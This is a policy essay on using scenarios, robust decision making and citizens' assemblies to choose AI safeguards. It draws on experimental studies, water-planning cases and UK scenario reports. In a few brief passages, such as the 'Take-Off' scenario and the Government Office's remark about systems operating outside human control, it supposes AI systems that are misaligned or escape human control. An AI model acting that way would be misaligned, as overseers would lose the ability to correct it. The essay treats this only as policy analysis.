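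The result most favourable to adaptive plans came from a workshop where 27 experts at a federal agency chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure. Beforehand, 65% of their recommendations committed to specific projects. After they had considered several scenarios, the share fell to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%. A similar shift in AI policy would move from a fixed ban, or a promise never to regulate, towards rules with triggers. But the more flexible strategies were labelled as such in the questionnaire, and none of the workshops had a control group, so a day's discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

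### Scenarios that people can follow

People can use a computer-generated scenario only if they understand it. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments on the results of scenario discovery. Users preferred simpler and more accurate scenarios. Analysts can sometimes produce these by "rotating" the factors, which means combining several into one.

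For the testing law, the earlier rule selects futures with at least two dangerous models from outside the law's reach and a miss rate of at least 30%. It selects 30 futures, including 20 of the 28 failures. A rotated rule uses a single condition instead. It adds the number of dangerous models that developers submit to four times the number from outside the law's reach, and selects the futures where the total is at least 16. This rule also selects 30 futures, but they include 21 of the failures.

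Users liked rotation mainly when it combined similar kinds of factors. The rotated rule for the testing law adds two counts of dangerous models, so people can probably make sense of the total. A rule that added the miss rate to the number of outside models would be harder to explain, even if it predicted failure well.

Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts, who found traditional written scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what to consider. They thought the computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were better for weighing trade-offs and making choices. An assembly could therefore start with written scenarios and move on to computer-derived ones when it compares safeguards. However, the experiments measured what users preferred, and people don't always make better decisions with the material they prefer.

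### Paying to avoid unknown odds

In Ellsberg's urn example, people prefer known odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Budescu, Broomell and colleagues (2014), in *Aided and unaided decisions with imprecise probabilities in the domain of losses*, looked for it in decisions about losses, which are closer to choosing a safeguard. Subjects' losses depended on balls drawn from an urn whose contents they knew only roughly. They tended to prefer safe actions even at a high price, and the tendency grew as the range of possible odds widened.

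Some subjects had one of two decision aids. One calculated the expected value of each action from probabilities that the subjects supplied. The other graphed the expected values over the whole range of plausible probabilities, much like a chart of break-even points. Both aids made people less eager to avoid vague odds. This is a reason to show citizens break-even probabilities, since they may otherwise give up a great deal for a safeguard just because nobody knows the odds.

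Budescu and colleagues then checked which decision rules fitted the choices. The worst-case rule fitted well. So did a model in which people infer a probability from what little they know and maximise expected value, especially when the odds were only slightly vague or people had an aid.

It is hard to tell from choices alone whether people are preparing for the worst case or supplying their own probabilities. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains between 10 and 30 red ones, and drawing a red ball costs $100. Someone who pays $22 to avoid the draw may be preparing for the worst case of 30 red balls, where the expected loss is $30, or may have guessed that there are 25. The worry that people supply their own probabilities is therefore well founded, at least for bets. An assembly's vote for a cautious safeguard wouldn't show how its members reasoned.

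Professionals also take shortcuts when a decision is due. *Lost in Projection*, an analysis of climate risk assessments, covers 24 cases in which estimates of sea-level rise informed a recommendation or decision. At that stage, single values became the most common way to represent the future, and scenarios disappeared.

The source of the uncertainty may matter too. Uncertainty about AI often involves open disagreement among experts, unlike uncertainty about the contents of an urn. *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (2012), an experimental study, concludes that people can treat the same probabilities differently in different contexts. An assembly might react differently to one expert who says "somewhere between 1% and 20%" than to two experts, one who says 1% and one who says 20%.

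### Do detailed stories make catastrophe seem likelier?

Citizens already have expectations about AI. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that the Swedish public's expectations match neither those of people who foresee catastrophe nor those of AI enthusiasts. Scenarios could change such expectations. Adding detail to a story can only make it less probable, because each detail might not happen, but it may also make the story easier to believe.

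*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI threatening humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The capability question mixed whether AI could cause a harm with how likely it was to do so.

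All groups, including those that had read a short text about catastrophe, continued to rate immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that people become more concerned about AI when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs, than when they describe extinction.

Longer exposure can have a larger effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median risk estimate of 89 attendees at a Harvard event rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band after an hour of talk and questions. Those who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The study had no control group, and the speaker, who co-wrote it, was arguing a case, so the change can't be attributed to vivid description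 alone.

Still, a 12-point shift could change which policy someone chooses. With the original scores in the invented example, the pause beats testing if loss of control is more than 30% likely. Someone who came in with an estimate of 20% and left with one of 32% would switch from testing to the pause, even though the table had not changed.

Reading about danger may also change how people rate a safeguard. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues had 97 American lay readers read excerpts from articles on catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards, the readers rated AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for fear of losing control was inconclusive. The questions about testing differed before and after, which may account for some of the change. But if the effect is real, a briefing on catastrophe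 will both raise people's estimate of the danger and lower the scores they give a testing law. Another 718 participants read neutral articles that either did or didn't describe AI in human terms, and the wording made little difference. Organisers should therefore pay more attention to which dangers a briefing covers than to whether it describes AI in human terms.

### When a risk that feels closer changes policy views

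An assembly chooses policies, so a shift in how people feel about a risk matters only if it also changes their policy views. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told American adults that AI able to replace many kinds of workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. Among the 2,440 participants, the forecasts taken together increased concern about unemployment but didn't change support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

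In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased people's worry about losing their jobs, perhaps because it seemed more credible than the earlier dates. The survey took place in March 2024, and those earlier dates may sound less far-fetched now.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a more personal kind of scenario in *The As-If Machine*. Participants spent several minutes writing a story about their own lives after a policy failure, while an AI system suggested details based on their circumstances. In one experiment (1,007 people), they imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist after cuts to medical training. In the other (894 people), they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily lives. Comparison groups read an expert-written story on the same issue or wrote about something unrelated.

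Writing the story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Writers also supported protecting satellites more than readers did, by 0.54 standard deviations, which would put the average writer ahead of about 70% of readers. But their support for science funding was only 0.16 standard deviations higher than readers' support, and it did not differ significantly from that of people who wrote about something unrelated.

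Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. People who knew little about science funding also changed their views more than those who knew it well. Many people are unfamiliar with AI catastrophe, which suggests that personal stories could have a large effect on an assembly, though the effect may shrink as the subject becomes more political. Organisers who use such stories should at least also write one about the costs of each safeguard, such as the story of a patient waiting for a treatment that a pause has delayed.

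### The experiment that would test the proposal

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the proposal's subject. In the study, 746 people helped divide an AI safety budget among competing priorities in three ways: by talking with four AI agents, by letting an agent speak for them, and by giving their views to a single AI model. People changed their views significantly after each process, and more when they took part themselves than when an agent represented them. The study did not compare ways of describing the future.

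| Study | Participants | What was at stake | Alone or in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | People managing an imaginary fishery | Fish stocks and catches | Both, in the project plan |
| Parker and colleagues | Users of scenarios; experts in interviews | Nothing; they judged the scenarios | Alone |
| Budescu and colleagues | Experimental subjects | Losses in a bet | Alone |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport professionals | Real infrastructure plans | Private answers, some after group discussion |
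| Hoes and Gilardi | Lay people | AI harms, including catastrophe | Alone |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Mostly non-experts who chose to attend | Human extinction or disempowerment | Private answers around a public talk |
| Hou and colleagues | Lay people | AI harms, including catastrophe | Alone |
| UC Merced | Lay people | Jobs | Alone |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Lay people | Medical care; satellite services | Alone, with an AI writing tool |
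| Anthis and colleagues | Members of the public | AI safety budgets | One person with AI systems |

None of these experiments had groups of lay people compare safeguards against AI catastrophe across several futures. A direct test would recruit people by lottery and randomly assign them to small groups. Every group would consider the same safeguards. Some groups would see experts' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, some would see a table of how each safeguard performs in each future, and some would see the table plus break-even probabilities. Before and after the discussion, each person would privately estimate how likely a catastrophe is and choose a safeguard.

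People should have to choose between safeguards, not just approve of them. In a study by Anthis and colleagues, AI agents representing simulated people agreed at the earliest opportunity when drafting general policy statements, and disagreed only when they had to divide a fixed budget. Asking separately how risky and how unpredictable AI seems, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does on two seven-point scales, would also help distinguish fear of catastrophe from dislike of unknown odds.

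The main result would be how closely people's choices follow their own estimates. Suppose that, in the groups shown experts' estimates, 70% of people whose own estimates are high choose the pause, compared with 30% of people whose own estimates are low. If the proposal works, this 40-point gap should be much smaller in the groups shown the table. If it stays near 40, people are supplying their own probabilities and the table has not brought their choices closer together. Researchers could also include a safeguard that does worse than another in every future. Anyone who chose it would probably have misunderstood the table.

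Two variations would test how much influence the organisers have over the vote. They could give some groups two-line descriptions of the futures and others full stories, to see whether vividness alone changes the vote. They could also present loss of control as one future to some groups and as three to others. In the invented example, splitting it this way changes the winner when the pass mark is 60.

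Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in support between two versions takes about 175 people per version, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success. But people who talk to one another don't give independent answers. With groups of eight and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 300 people, or 38 groups, per version. Comparing the gaps between people with high and low estimates would take even more people. The three main versions would need about 900 people, far more than one citizens' assembly has but less than a tenth of the number that Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

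## What happened when stakeholders used these methods

A trial with 900 people could show how the format affects choices, but field cases can't, because nobody makes the same real decision both with and without the methods. Field cases do have the advantage of involving people who had to consider budgets, rivals and voters. Participants' satisfaction, changed decisions and good outcomes each need separate evidence, because people may like a process that doesn't change their decisions, and a changed decision may still turn out badly.

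### Four workshops at a Californian water agency

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency (IEUA), the Californian agency whose modelled high-cost cases fell from nearly 120 to about 30, served some 800,000 people. According to RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008), slightly more than half of its water came from local groundwater in 2005, a third from imports and about 1% from recycled wastewater. The agency planned to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycling more than sixfold by 2025. Its managers were confident that the plan would work if the climate stayed as it had been, but they had not yet considered climate change.

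RAND researchers, funded by the US National Science Foundation, held four workshops for the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community representatives. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the workshops, partly to help researchers refine the approach, because scientists were still debating how best to describe uncertain climate information to its users. The first three workshops compared conventional scenarios, probabilities and robust decision making (RDM). *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) shows what the participants saw.

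The four conventional scenarios combined two climates with two outcomes, in which the agency either met or missed the recycling and groundwater goals in its plan. In the slightly warmer and wetter climate, there were no shortages either way. In the hotter and drier climate, there were shortages in 19% of years if the agency met its goals and 42% if it didn't, so the obvious lesson was to meet them.

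To estimate the probabilities, the researchers combined 21 climate models, giving more weight to those that reproduced the past climate well and agreed with the others. They also asked planners and community members how likely the agency was to meet its goals. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning*, a 2015 draft report by the firm Stratus Consulting, reports that the estimated chance of a shortage was only 7% if the agency met its goals. The group rejected this approach very early because its members did not believe the probabilities. Their distrust was reasonable, because climate models can agree when they share a mistake, so agreement is a doubtful reason for giving a model more weight.

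For RDM, the researchers ran the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure if its total cost over 35 years exceeded $3.75 billion. Three conditions together accounted for 70% of the failures: a sharp fall in rainfall, a large effect of climate change on imports, and less water seeping into the groundwater basin.

Lempert reports how participants rated the conventional scenarios and the ones from RDM.

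| Statement | Conventional scenarios | RDM scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

RDM did better on one question, no better on another and far worse on the third. The bad result came from people who worked with water plans or had a close interest in them, and researchers were there to explain the charts. Members of a citizens' assembly would start with less knowledge and would later have to defend their recommendations to people who hadn't attended.

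The fourth workshop compared ways of displaying RDM results. Afterwards, 35% of participants said the consequences of bad climate change now seemed more serious, and 40% thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely than before. RDM is designed to avoid arguments about probability, but it had raised many participants' own estimates, perhaps partly because of the choice of futures. RAND's comparison of costs used only futures in which rainfall declined, although the climate projections allowed for an increase of about 10%. This is a sensible way to test a plan against drought, but people who see 200 dry futures, with the plan failing in most of them, could easily conclude that drought is likely.

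However, the participants didn't become fatalistic. Three-quarters said they had underestimated how well the agency's planners could manage the effects, and support for early spending on water efficiency rose. Lempert concludes that analysts should present uncertainty together with effective responses to it. This seems to be good advice for AI too, but there was no comparison group, so a day's discussion of droughts and remedies might have had the same effect without RDM.

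### Did the analysis change the agency's decision?

Accounts of how the analysis affected the agency's decisions conflict. Lempert says it helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency immediately, and to monitor its supplies and adapt later. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* says decision makers used the RDM results to expand and speed up investment in recycled water and groundwater desalination, but on the same page it says the additional analysis did not affect their final decision. Richard Atwater, the general manager at the time, was unsure whether support for the plan had grown because of the results or because a respected organisation had led the discussions.

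The analysis may have mainly strengthened the case for what the agency already wanted to do. RAND says the agency used the results to show partner agencies the benefits of its existing plan and to explain why it should go further. That was useful, but it is different from helping people with opposing views reach a decision.

The decision was also unusually easy. The agency expected many local sources, including efficiency, to become cheaper than imported water, so acting early would save money as well as reduce the risk from drought. RAND calls this a "fortuitous position". Even a manager who expected no climate change would have had a reason to invest. But RAND adds that moving fast could take up a lot of staff time and political goodwill, which the model did not include.

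After the study, the agency chose conventional scenario planning for its future work because RDM was harder and more expensive. The agency had also hoped for a short list of threats to use as signposts. According to *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning*, RDM produced one for a small set of nine futures, but not when the analysts expanded the set to more than 2,000. RAND instead reports 200 futures and three main conditions. Whichever account is right, testing more futures can make the results less useful to the people who asked for them.

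The Inland Empire Utilities Agency still continued to test plans in many futures. It worked with RAND again on its *Integrated Water Resources Plan* (2016), which aims to "plan for a deeply uncertain future". Technical staff from the local cities and water companies met once or twice a month to check assumptions and results, and took their findings to water managers and then to elected policymakers. They used a planning tool to combine possible projects into eight portfolios, which RAND tested under 106 climate projections. The agency's *Climate Change Action Plan* (2019) reports that four of the eight met demand in over 90% of the demand scenarios.

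The 2019 plan lists four steps for this study: collecting futures, building a simple model of supply and demand, letting planners put together portfolios, and comparing how the portfolios perform. None of these steps uses an algorithm to search for the conditions of failure. So the agency seems to have kept the part of the method that people could follow and left out the part they had found hardest to explain. Its return to RAND is better evidence that it found the approach useful than any rating at the end of a workshop.

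### The Colorado River

The Inland Empire participants mostly wanted the same thing, a reliable and affordable water supply. The Colorado River is a harder case because seven US states, 30 Native American tribes and Mexico compete for its water, and some 40 million people depend on it.

In an earlier round of planning, analysts ran the federal government's models of the river through about 24,000 futures, varying the climate, the demand for water and how politicians would respond to a crisis. They grouped the futures by the response each would require from the river's managers: carrying on as usual, moderate adaptation or, in the worst futures, transforming how the region uses water. The analysts then drew a chart where people could find their position based on how likely they thought the easiest and hardest groups were, without having to agree on a number, as with break-even probabilities.

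In 2026 the states still had not agreed how to divide the water. The US Department of the Interior released its final environmental study in July, after years of stalled negotiations (Cohen, 2026, *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*). The plan made steep cuts for the downstream states of Arizona, California and Nevada but left upstream reductions voluntary (Bolster, 2026, *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts*). Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, describes the federal approach as cautious but warns that it might set off a legal fight.

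In August, the Interior Department (2026) finalized the decision. It set a ten-year framework with a wide range of possible operations, but detailed rules only for 2027 and 2028. Officials can write later rules in response to the drought and any agreement the states reach. The decision has the form of an adaptive plan. It came when the river's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, had just reached record lows. Their combined contents were the lowest since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

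The earlier analysis may not have caused the deadlock, since states with legal rights to defend might have failed to agree whatever method they used. But the case does show that a robustness test can leave unsettled who bears the cuts. Suppose the river's users must cut 12 units in a dry future. One plan takes all 12 from the downstream states, and another takes six each from the upstream and downstream states. Both plans leave the reservoirs at the same level, so an analyst who scores plans by reservoir level will find them equally robust, even though the states will fight over how to divide the cuts.

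Analysts can score each state's losses separately, and the Upper Colorado study showed why they should, since neighbouring users faced very different threats. But someone must still decide how much loss to accept in one state to spare another. A conditional pause on AI raises the same problem. It might score well on global harm in every future while nearly all of the burden falls on a few companies, or on the one country where most of them are based.

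### A pilot in three Swedish municipalities

Wester (2021), in *Robust municipal decision making*, tested a simpler version of these methods in three coastal municipalities in Sweden, one in the Stockholm region and two further north. Their populations ranged from about 25,000 to about 100,000, and each was planning new housing on land exposed to sea level rise. Eighteen officials took part, including planners, environmental specialists and landscape architects. The researchers held 32 interviews with them, some before the test and some after.

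The participants attended three day-long workshops, a few weeks apart. In the first, they agreed on a goal for the site and said how often each part of it could fail without spoiling the whole. One municipality decided it could accept flood damage to property once in 100 years, but rescue services should lose access to the area no more than once in 1,000 years. The researchers linked these limits to the current sea level and prepared maps showing how different rises in sea level would affect the site.

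In the second workshop, participants used the maps to find weak points and suggest remedies. Remedies for keeping care for elderly people going during a flood, for example, included building barriers, clearing the ground floor or stocking up on food and hygiene supplies. The researchers then drew "adaptive pathways", diagrams showing up to what sea level each measure would work and which measures could follow. At the third workshop, each municipality chose the pathway it thought best and examined it in detail.

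The officials valued discussing a project with colleagues from other departments, whom they normally consulted through a checklist. Working on a familiar place made the uncertainty feel more concrete. The discussions also showed that the municipalities should have invited their rescue and social services as well. Most participants found the pathways clear and easy to communicate, as long as the presenter could explain the assumptions.

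Three to five months later, though, participants struggled to remember the difference between setting a goal and saying when failure would be acceptable, which was the central idea of the first workshop. Most also could not recall the measures they had suggested until the interviewer showed them the map. Wester reports no case of a municipality carrying out its chosen pathway.

The pilot's pathways did not include costs, and the officials thought it unreasonable to take a proposal to politicians without saying what it would cost. The municipalities also lacked people who could run such workshops, produce the maps and interpret climate science without the research team. Staff could not regularly spare three days, and they asked for a shorter version but could not say which parts to keep.

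The most serious limit was that no politicians attended. The people who learned from the analysis could not approve the spending, so even an excellent analysis would not have helped much. The officials expected politicians to resist paying for flood protection, because they serve four-year terms and the worst flooding might be 50 or 100 years away. Many participants wished that politicians had attended, but thought it unrealistic to expect this in future.

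Uncertainty also gave politicians a reason to do nothing. One official said that decision makers ask what is really going to happen and leave the matter out of the plan when nobody can tell them. The officials compromised too. An environmental specialist admitted that "you always choose a mid-range scenario", despite knowing that they should plan for the worst case. Some feared that colleagues would dismiss a worst-case scenario as scaremongering. This resembles the worry that people shown several futures will plan for only one of them. Here, though, they chose the future that was easiest to defend, which was not necessarily the one they thought most likely.

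### What 50 cases show about participation

Three cases could be unrepresentative. *Knowledge co-production for decision-making in human-natural systems under uncertainty* (Moallemi, Zare and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 cases from 26 countries, in fields such as water, energy, farming and conservation. It examined co-production, in which analysts and the people affected work out the problem and its solutions together.

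The reviewers found 246 publications in a literature search, kept the 36 that met their criteria, and added 14 more that they already knew of. They scored every case from 1 to 4 on nine features. Three concerned whether the analysts involved other people to frame the problem, to solve it or to put the solution into practice. Three concerned who took part, when, and whether information flowed in one direction or both. The other three concerned the project's attention to power, politics and change in practice.

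An algorithm then grouped cases with similar scores. The reviewers added groups until another would explain less than five percentage points more of the variation between cases, which left four broad strategies. One aims for innovative, robust and fair decisions, and another extends the work across systems that affect one another, such as water and farming. A third encourages people to learn from each other and widens participation, and a fourth focuses on putting results into practice.

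The review also names five areas that need improvement: the diversity of participants, collaborative action, power relationships, the inclusiveness of governance, and transformative change. Diversity and power relationships matter most for the AI proposal. Inviting more kinds of people to a workshop doesn't give them equal influence. A farmer and a ministry can both attend, while the ministry pays for the model, approves the list of policies and decides what to do with the results. Similarly, citizens could freely discuss a list of AI safeguards that a government or a company had already chosen.

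These gaps are more worrying because the reviewers looked for projects that engaged with the people affected, so their sample should be better than average on participation. However, several of the reviewers had worked on such cases themselves, and they suggested over a quarter of the sample, so the four strategies may partly reflect what specialists in the field already admire.

Moallemi and colleagues say they scored the impact that projects intended and prepared for, and did not evaluate what happened afterwards. A high score for "change" therefore means that a project's analysts thought carefully about how to bring it about. The review doesn't show whether robust plans lead to fewer floods or cheaper water.

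### Why evidence on outcomes is so scarce

Even the best evaluator would struggle to show that one of these plans had worked, because only one future happens and a precaution may help only in futures that don't. If the Inland Empire stays wet, its early investments will look unnecessary as protection against drought, but that won't show that making them was a mistake.

Comparing many agencies would help. Suppose regular updates cut the chance of excessive costs from 60% to 15%, the shares of failures in RAND's 200 futures. These shares are not forecasts, but they give an idea of scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this very large effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 17 agencies that update their plans and 17 that don't. Each agency would also need its own independent climate, but neighbouring agencies share the same droughts, and the results might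 take decades.

Researchers could more easily find out whether the methods change decisions by asking an agency to record its preferred plan before the analysis, then checking what it had approved and funded a year or two later. At the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, such a record might have shown whether RDM led to the extra investment or only supported it. A government that commissions a citizens' assembly on AI could do this at almost no cost by publishing, before the assembly meets, the safeguards it intends to adopt.

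### How far the cases carry over to AI

The Inland Empire participants distrusted the climate probabilities, but the water model used the agency's own plans and data, and managers knew roughly what each source of water would cost. An assembly on AI would have neither advantage, so participants could reject the results of the analysis as easily as they reject an estimate of catastrophe risk, and for much the same reasons.

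The Swedish pilot is therefore closer to what an assembly could do, since it relied more on maps and discussion than on large numbers of model runs. It suggests that people with ordinary jobs can set goals, look for weak points and plan responses in three days, but that experts will need to do a lot of preparation between meetings. Forgetting the details may do less harm in an assembly, because its members go home after voting. It would matter more for the officials who have to carry out the recommendations and explain them to ministers.

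The Swedish pass marks are harder to transfer to AI policy because checking them requires estimating probabilities. Citizens could well choose a limit of one failure in 1,000 years based on their values, but that limit also implies a probability of about 5% for at least one failure over 50 years. A limit of one in 100 years allows about 40%. Engineers can estimate whether a sea wall meets such a limit, although the Swedish officials doubted even those estimates. If citizens said that losing control of AI must happen no more than once in 10,000 years, nobody could tell whether a testing law met the limit without making the kind of estimate that started the dispute. For the worst AI harms, an assembly would do better to set pass marks for things people can measure, such as how many days a regulator needs to withdraw a dangerous model.

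The options also differ. Saving water made sense for the Inland Empire in nearly any climate because it was expected to cost less than importing more. Some AI safeguards may be similar, as incident reporting was in the invented example once it became cheap enough. Success with cheap measures is weak evidence about a long pause in AI development, which would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small. The discouraging experience on the Colorado River is a better guide to what happens when a policy imposes large losses on particular groups.

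The participants in all three cases were managers, officials, governments and people with an interest in the outcome, not citizens chosen by lottery. Many had the power to act on what they learned or knew people who did. Randomly selected citizens have less at stake in any one company or agency, which may make them fairer judges of who should bear the costs, but they have no budget or authority. The Swedish experience suggests that ministers or legislators should join some sessions and that every safeguard should come with a cost estimate, because officials will find it hard to promote a recommendation without one.

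The choice of facilitator may matter as much as the choice of method. Atwater came to believe that the process matters more than the analytic tool, and regular meetings with all the main stakeholders were the most useful part of the work in the Inland Empire. RAND could lead those meetings because the participants respected it and it had no commercial interest in the water. An assembly on AI would need an organiser trusted by both worried and sceptical experts, but many of the people who know the technology best work for the companies that the safeguards would restrict.

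## Which AI safeguards experts judge to hold up across different futures

Citizens can choose a robust safeguard only if one exists. The evidence on whether one does comes mostly from experts' judgement, because there is no trusted computer model of AI safeguards. Researchers have asked experts to rate policies, people with opposing forecasts have written down what they agree on, and governments have published scenarios for testing policies.

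### A RAND panel rates 11 kinds of policy

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports an online Delphi study that RAND ran in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures by how desirable and how feasible each was as a way of getting developers to make a catastrophe less likely.

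The experts were unsure whether most categories were desirable or feasible, and they became more sceptical about feasibility by the end. The most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. The experts also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest starting with measures that don't need the federal government, and improving them with well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers who probe AI systems for faults.

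These ratings are only a rough guide to robustness. The experts rated each category overall, not separately for each future, so someone who rated mandatory audits poorly may have thought that audits don't work, that catastrophe is too unlikely to justify them, or that Congress would never pass them. The panel was also so small that two people could shift any percentage by eight points.

An earlier and larger survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), had more hopeful results. In it, 76 experts in fields from AI safety to critical infrastructure and discrimination rated 27 measures and considered a broad range of them effective. The two surveys used different panels and lists of measures, which may explain much of the contrast. But experts can also believe, without contradiction, that many safeguards would work and that few governments will adopt them.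 A citizens' assembly should see judgements about effectiveness and adoption separately, because a public recommendation might itself make a policy more feasible.

### What two opposing camps both accept

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, both published in April 2025, give very different forecasts. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world within about a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI systems automate AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the critics of catastrophe estimates, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and expect gradual change, like that brought by electricity or the internet. In their newsletter of the same name, they write that a middle ground is hard to find, partly because people committed to one worldview struggle to understand the other.

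Several of these people nevertheless agreed on a good deal. At a workshop in July 2025, participants from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Three members of the *AI 2027* team then joined Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

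| Subject | What both camps accept | Where they still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Fund the research, but treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will help manage AI's effects; the *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman |
| Critical systems | Current AI must not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions | The *AI 2027* team might hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof that the systems are safe |
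| Transparency and auditing | Developers must disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should evaluate systems during and after training | No difference stated |
| Finding problems | Stronger protection for whistleblowers; safe harbours for independent researchers | No difference stated |
| Government capacity | Governments should build the expertise to follow the industry, evaluate models and coordinate defences | No difference stated |
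| Automated AI research | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | The *AI 2027* team expects an explosion in AI's abilities; Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data |

The six writers describe many of these actions as "sensible in any possible future world", which is close to calling them robust. Their agreement is better evidence of robustness than the RAND ratings, because each camp had reason to reject policies that made sense only under the other's forecast. But the list doesn't include a pause, a licensing scheme or a rule on releasing model weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers. Whether these policies make sense depends more than most on which forecast is right.

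Similar expectations for the next few years also contributed to the agreement. Both camps thought that strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. In November 2025, the three *AI 2027* members' median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than in April. Because these dates moved so quickly, they could move back, and then the *AI 2027* team may want stricter measures at once, while Narayanan and Kapoor may see no reason for them.

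Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for agreement at a more general level. They argue that humanity needs a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful agency, and that building it requires enough stability between rival powers. People in both camps could accept that, but a minister couldn't use it to decide whether to license AI developers.

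### Official scenarios for testing policies

In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science brought together more than 70 experts to develop scenarios of AI in 2030. They picked five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* leaves out government interventions so that policymakers can add their own and see how they perform.

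The updated version, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty and again has five scenarios.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | People use AI widely, and security measures struggle to contain many harms |
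| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | International standards keep systems mostly secure, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Many people lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Misaligned systems pose severe risks, and competition pushes safety aside |

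The office gives no probabilities for its scenarios. It says that departments widely used the first set of scenarios to test policies, and it encourages them to adapt the new set to their own fields. *AI Scenarios 2030* describes the futures but doesn't test safeguards against them, so it doesn't list any that passed.

Any such list would depend on the choice of scenarios. Take-Off is the only scenario defined by severe risk from misaligned systems, so a policy that failed only there would pass in four of the five. A strict pause might look worthwhile in only one scenario. An official who only counted passes would be giving Take-Off a weight of 20% without having judged how likely it is.

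In the Open Frontier scenario, AI progress slows, but many harms still get past the security measures. The Government Office for Science finds that AI could do significant damage even without dramatic improvements, for instance through cyberattacks or systems operating outside human control. This supports preparing for incidents whether progress is fast or slow.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, convened 54 experts in 2023 to study AI's possible futures. According to the OECD (2023), they generally agreed on the value of exploring several futures, and some suggested using scenarios to test regulations. Some also warned that governments tend to regulate hypothetical harms too early. The experts disagreed about open-source models and existential risk, and did not want a forced consensus. One suggestion was to reduce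 the disagreement about how likely existential risks are, because that would make effective policy possible. Methods for deep uncertainty are meant to let policymakers choose without first agreeing on those probabilities.

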